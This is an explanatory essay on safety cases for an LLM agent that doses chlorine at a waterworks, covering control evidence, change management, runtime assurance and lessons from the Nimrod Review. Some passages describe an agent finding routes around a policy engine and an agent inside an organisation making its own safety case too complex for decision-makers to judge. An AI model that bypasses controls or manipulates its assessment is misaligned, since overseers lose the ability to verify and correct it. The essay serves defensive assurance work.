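The rules still cap the dose at 3.0 mg/l, so the argument about excess chlorine still partly holds. But if an assessor gives only the credit allowed for ordinary control software, excess chlorine could occur 7.3 times a year instead of once in 1,000 years.

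The claim about too little chlorine has no remaining support, because none of the three proofs shows that anything else would raise the dose when the agent fails to.

Adding the staged trials would help somewhat. At 12 storms a year, 3,000 simulated storms without a failure support a claim of no more than one failure in about 83 years, which is close to the target. But the whole claim would then depend on the simulated river resembling the real one, and no backup pump would start if it didn't.

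What the three proofs still support is this:

> Every command that reached the controller obeyed the approved rules, and nobody has altered the record.

A regulator could accept that claim and still refuse permission, because the claim doesn't cover the water. The works could restore part of the original case by limiting the dose to between 2.2 and 3.0 mg/l, as described earlier. It would still have to build the policy engine to the safety standard before claiming that the engine fails very rarely.

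### What has to be redone after a change

A safety case covers particular versions of a system. Lee and colleagues point out that an LLM's vendor may update it without the knowledge of the organisation using it, so the organisation cannot assume that it is still running the system it assessed. The operator should therefore require the vendor to keep each version fixed and give notice before replacing it.

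The next table covers three changes the vendor might make: installing a new model, telling the agent in its prompt to save chlorine, and giving the agent a new tool that switches the water intake from the river to a reservoir.

| Evidence | New model | New prompt | New tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard analysis | Review | Review | Redo |
| Interlock | Keep | Keep | Keep, if the tool cannot affect it |
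| Monitor and backup pump | Keep | Keep | Redo for reservoir water |
| Analysis of the policy rules | Keep | Keep | Redo with the new command |
| Proof of mediation | Keep, if the network and logins are unchanged | Keep | Redo |
| Staged trials | Redo | Redo | Redo |
| Human approval | Repeat the drills | Repeat if the agent's messages change | Redo |
| Logs | Keep as a record of the old version | Keep as a record of the old version | Keep as a record of the old version |

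Most of the hardware evidence is still valid with a new model because it doesn't depend on what the agent chooses. The staged trials must be run again, but ten computers could repeat all 3,000 storms in a week. The new tool is a bigger problem than the new model, even though it may be only a few lines of code. The backup pump's fixed dose of 2.5 mg/l was right for river water, but reservoir water may use up a different amount of chlorine.

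Evidence that the agent can't bypass the policy engine holds up better when the model is replaced than evidence that it hasn't done so. If the network has no other route to the controller, even a more capable model can't bypass the engine. But a year of logs in which the old model never found another route doesn't show that the new model won't find one.

Engineers have trouble keeping safety cases up to date even for ordinary systems. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey which found that the work is largely manual, costly and prone to errors, and that engineers tend to overestimate how much of a case a change affects.

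A regulator could reduce the work by agreeing on the procedure for changes beforehand. Mirto and colleagues mention final guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration on predetermined change control plans for medical devices that use AI. In such a plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make and how it will test them, and the regulator reviews the plan before the manufacturer makes them. The works and its regulator could agree that a new model may start after it passes the 3,000 storms and a month of running without control, while any new tool needs a new application.

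Software can enforce part of this. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026) reviews 44 studies of monitoring and auditing for machine-learning systems. It describes release software that blocks any update that misses a safety threshold or whose origin nobody can verify. Many of the studies only proposed a design or built a prototype, and fewer tested one under realistic conditions.

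### Checking the case while the agent runs

The assumptions behind a safety case can also fail even when nobody has changed the system. For example, a new housing estate upstream might send dirtier water into the river. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Singapore's framework for AI agents calls for checking, after deployment, that an agent still works as expected. The report also warns that an agent's stored memories can make it less safe over time, which is another reason to clear them regularly.

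Zabolotnii proposes a runtime assurance contract, under which the agent's permission to act depends on the current evidence. Each action must pass every mandatory check, and an unknown result counts as a failure. A human approval applies only to the versions and data that the person saw. If an operator agrees at 09:00 to let the agent resume control and the rules change at 09:05, the approval lapses.

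The alternative is to add up the warning signs and block an action if the total is high. Zabolotnii compared the two methods on 174 invented cases in which a coding agent wanted to change a file. One scoring rule used settings from a software vendor's published example. It gave three warning signs weights of 0.45, 0.30 and 0.25, and blocked an action if the total reached 0.6. No single warning sign could reach 0.6, so an action with one serious fault could pass if everything else looked fine. The rule let through 56 of the 63 actions it should have blocked, while the contract's checks let through none.

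The scoring rule performed as well as the mandatory checks when Zabolotnii lowered its threshold to 0.05. He proved that, for yes-or-no warnings, the two methods always agree if the threshold is no higher than the smallest weight, here 0.25. The advantage of mandatory checks is that nobody can accidentally choose weights that let a good result cancel out a bad one. The separate test described earlier showed that both methods miss a hazard that no check detects.

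Zabolotnii also wrote 18 short scenarios to test the rules about versions and approvals. The full contract gave the intended answer in all 18, but a variant that kept accepting old approvals after a change got only 13 right. In another test with 72 attempted actions, the contract and a conventional system that enforced the same policy both got every answer right. These were all artificial software tasks, and Zabolotnii did not release the program behind the first experiment, so others can't rerun it. The results support the logic of the contract but are little evidence of how it would work at a plant.

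Abeywickrama and colleagues connect the safety case to mathematical checks of the design. Their example is a robot that patrols four points in a nuclear storage facility and measures radiation. A simple safety controller slows the robot at one radiation level and stops it at a higher one. They used one program to check every possible sequence of events in a model of this controller. The model had only 209 states in the basic check, and the program confirmed that the model could not get stuck and always behaved predictably. A second program calculated probabilities, such as the chance that the robot enters a forbidden area.

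Whenever an engineer saves a change to the list of properties for the second program, the software repeats the calculation and rewrites the matching part of the safety case. This keeps outdated results out of that part. Engineers still have to link the first program's results to the case by hand.

The researchers also plan to monitor assumptions during operation and reopen any claim whose assumptions fail. At the works, if the river's use of chlorine rose faster than the monitor's calculation allows, the software would mark the claim about too little chlorine as open, and the backup pump could run until engineers had reviewed the claim. So far, the researchers have built only the design-stage part and tested it on a model of an invented mission. The approach would suit the works' monitor, which has a few simple states, but not the agent's LLM.

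### The Nimrod safety case

The best-known criticism of safety cases comes from the inquiry into the loss of a British Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft. The aircraft caught fire in the air over Afghanistan on 2 September 2006 after fuel leaked onto a hot pipe, and all 14 people on board died. The manufacturer had recently completed a safety case for the aircraft that missed this danger.

*The Nimrod Review* (2009), led by Charles Haddon-Cave, concluded that work on the Nimrod aircraft's safety case had been hopeless from the start. According to its executive summary, those involved widely assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years, and the safety case became a paperwork exercise. In his speech *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017), Haddon-Cave added that 40% of the risks were still open or poorly controlled, including the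 one that destroyed the aircraft. The people who flew and maintained the Nimrod had no part in writing the safety case, and few of them knew it existed.

Haddon-Cave found similar problems in military safety cases generally. Consultants wrote long documents about equipment they might never have seen, and auditors checked the process without asking whether the argument was sound. He also warned that complex diagrams of arguments, some of them yards long, can give readers false confidence.

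LLMs make such a document even easier to produce, because they can write hundreds of convincing pages in an afternoon, and the vendor might use the same model that runs the agent. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) warns that an agent inside an organisation could influence its own assessment, for example by making the case too complex for the decision-maker to understand. It recommends that the safety case address how much weight to give any material the assessed system helped to produce. If the agent drafted the list of storms for its own trials, the regulator should know this and add other storms.

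A regulator given evidence without an argument cannot tell what is missing. The works could have collected perfect test results for the interlock and the backup pump and still have overlooked the 20 minutes of untreated water. According to Feakins and colleagues, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt argues that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence instead of writing safety cases. His view has some merit, since a fluent argument can make weak evidence look strong.

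Haddon-Cave himself wanted to keep safety cases and called them invaluable when people use them properly. His recommendations and those of other safety engineers suggest several protections:

- **Independent review.** Someone who didn't write the case should try to defeat it. After the Review, Britain set up the Military Aviation Authority as an independent regulator, according to DE&S, which buys equipment for the armed forces.
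- **Recorded doubts.** The case should list the open defeaters and argue that the operator controls the risks, without starting from the assumption that the system is safe. Haddon-Cave wanted to rename safety cases "risk cases" for this reason, though Feakins and colleagues report that the Ministry of Defence later rejected the idea.
- **A regulator able to challenge.** The regulator needs the power to demand another test and enough knowledge to choose a useful one.
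- **Short documents by people who know the plant.** Operators at the works would probably think of a siphoning pump before a consultant did.

The last two are connected, because a small water office can challenge a ten-page argument far more easily than an 800-page one. It would also benefit from other regulators' help. Lee and colleagues propose a shared register of safety cases that officials have checked. If 500 waterworks used the same agent, a defeater that an inspector found at one could then prompt checks at the other 499.

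### Do safety cases make anything safer?

There is little good evidence on whether safety cases work, although Britain has used them for six decades. In an interim evaluation of the offshore regulations that followed the Piper Alpha disaster, HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, found evidence that risk had fallen substantially. Managers generally supported safety cases, and workers said they felt more confident about offshore safety. By the end of 1995, companies had spent between £1.2 billion and £1.4 billion to comply.

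HSE was evaluating rules that it enforced itself, and it had no comparison group because all offshore installations had to follow them. Companies also had other reasons to improve safety after a disaster on that scale. The reduction in risk may well have been real, but the evaluation can't show how much of it came from writing safety cases.

The evidence is less encouraging from British hospitals, where clinical teams wrote 13 safety cases for parts of their patients' care. THIS Institute's *What can safety cases offer for patient safety* reports that the teams dealt with some risks fairly easily, but others came from problems that no team or hospital could fix. The institute considers the approach promising in principle and calls for rigorous evaluation before hospitals adopt it more widely.

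Dosing agents would allow a better experiment. Suppose 100 works applied to install the same agent. Regulators could have an outside team challenge the safety cases of 50 chosen at random, and review the other 50 as usual. Before any agent took control, inspectors could run the same fault tests at all 100 works and count how many dangerous faults remained in each group.
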